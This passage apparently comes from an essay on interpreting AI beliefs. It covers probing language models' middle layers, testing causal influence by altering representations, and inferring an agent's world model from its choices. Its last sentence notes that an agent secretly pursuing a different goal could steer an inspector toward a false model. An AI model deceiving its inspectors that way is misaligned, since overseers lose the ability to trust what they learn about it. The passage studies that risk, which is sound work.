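Decoding a belief also doesn't show whether it affects what the system does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) studies language models that infer a user's preferences and choose among flights. After fine-tuning, probes can read the models' beliefs from the middle layers onwards, both before and after new evidence, but the paper concludes that the probes can't show whether those beliefs affect the choice. To test this, an inspector would have to alter the representation and check that the choice changes as it should under the new belief. For example, changing the tiger counter from 1 to 2 makes the machine open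 the right door. That would show that the count affects the choice, but not that the machine contains the number 0.970.

An inspector without access to the activations could give the agent the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues, and infer from its choices what it expects its actions to do. This works even if the agent is wrong about the world, as long as it is nearly optimal according to its own model. But the agent must pursue the goals it is given, and an agent secretly pursuing another goal could make choices that lead the inspector to infer a false model.
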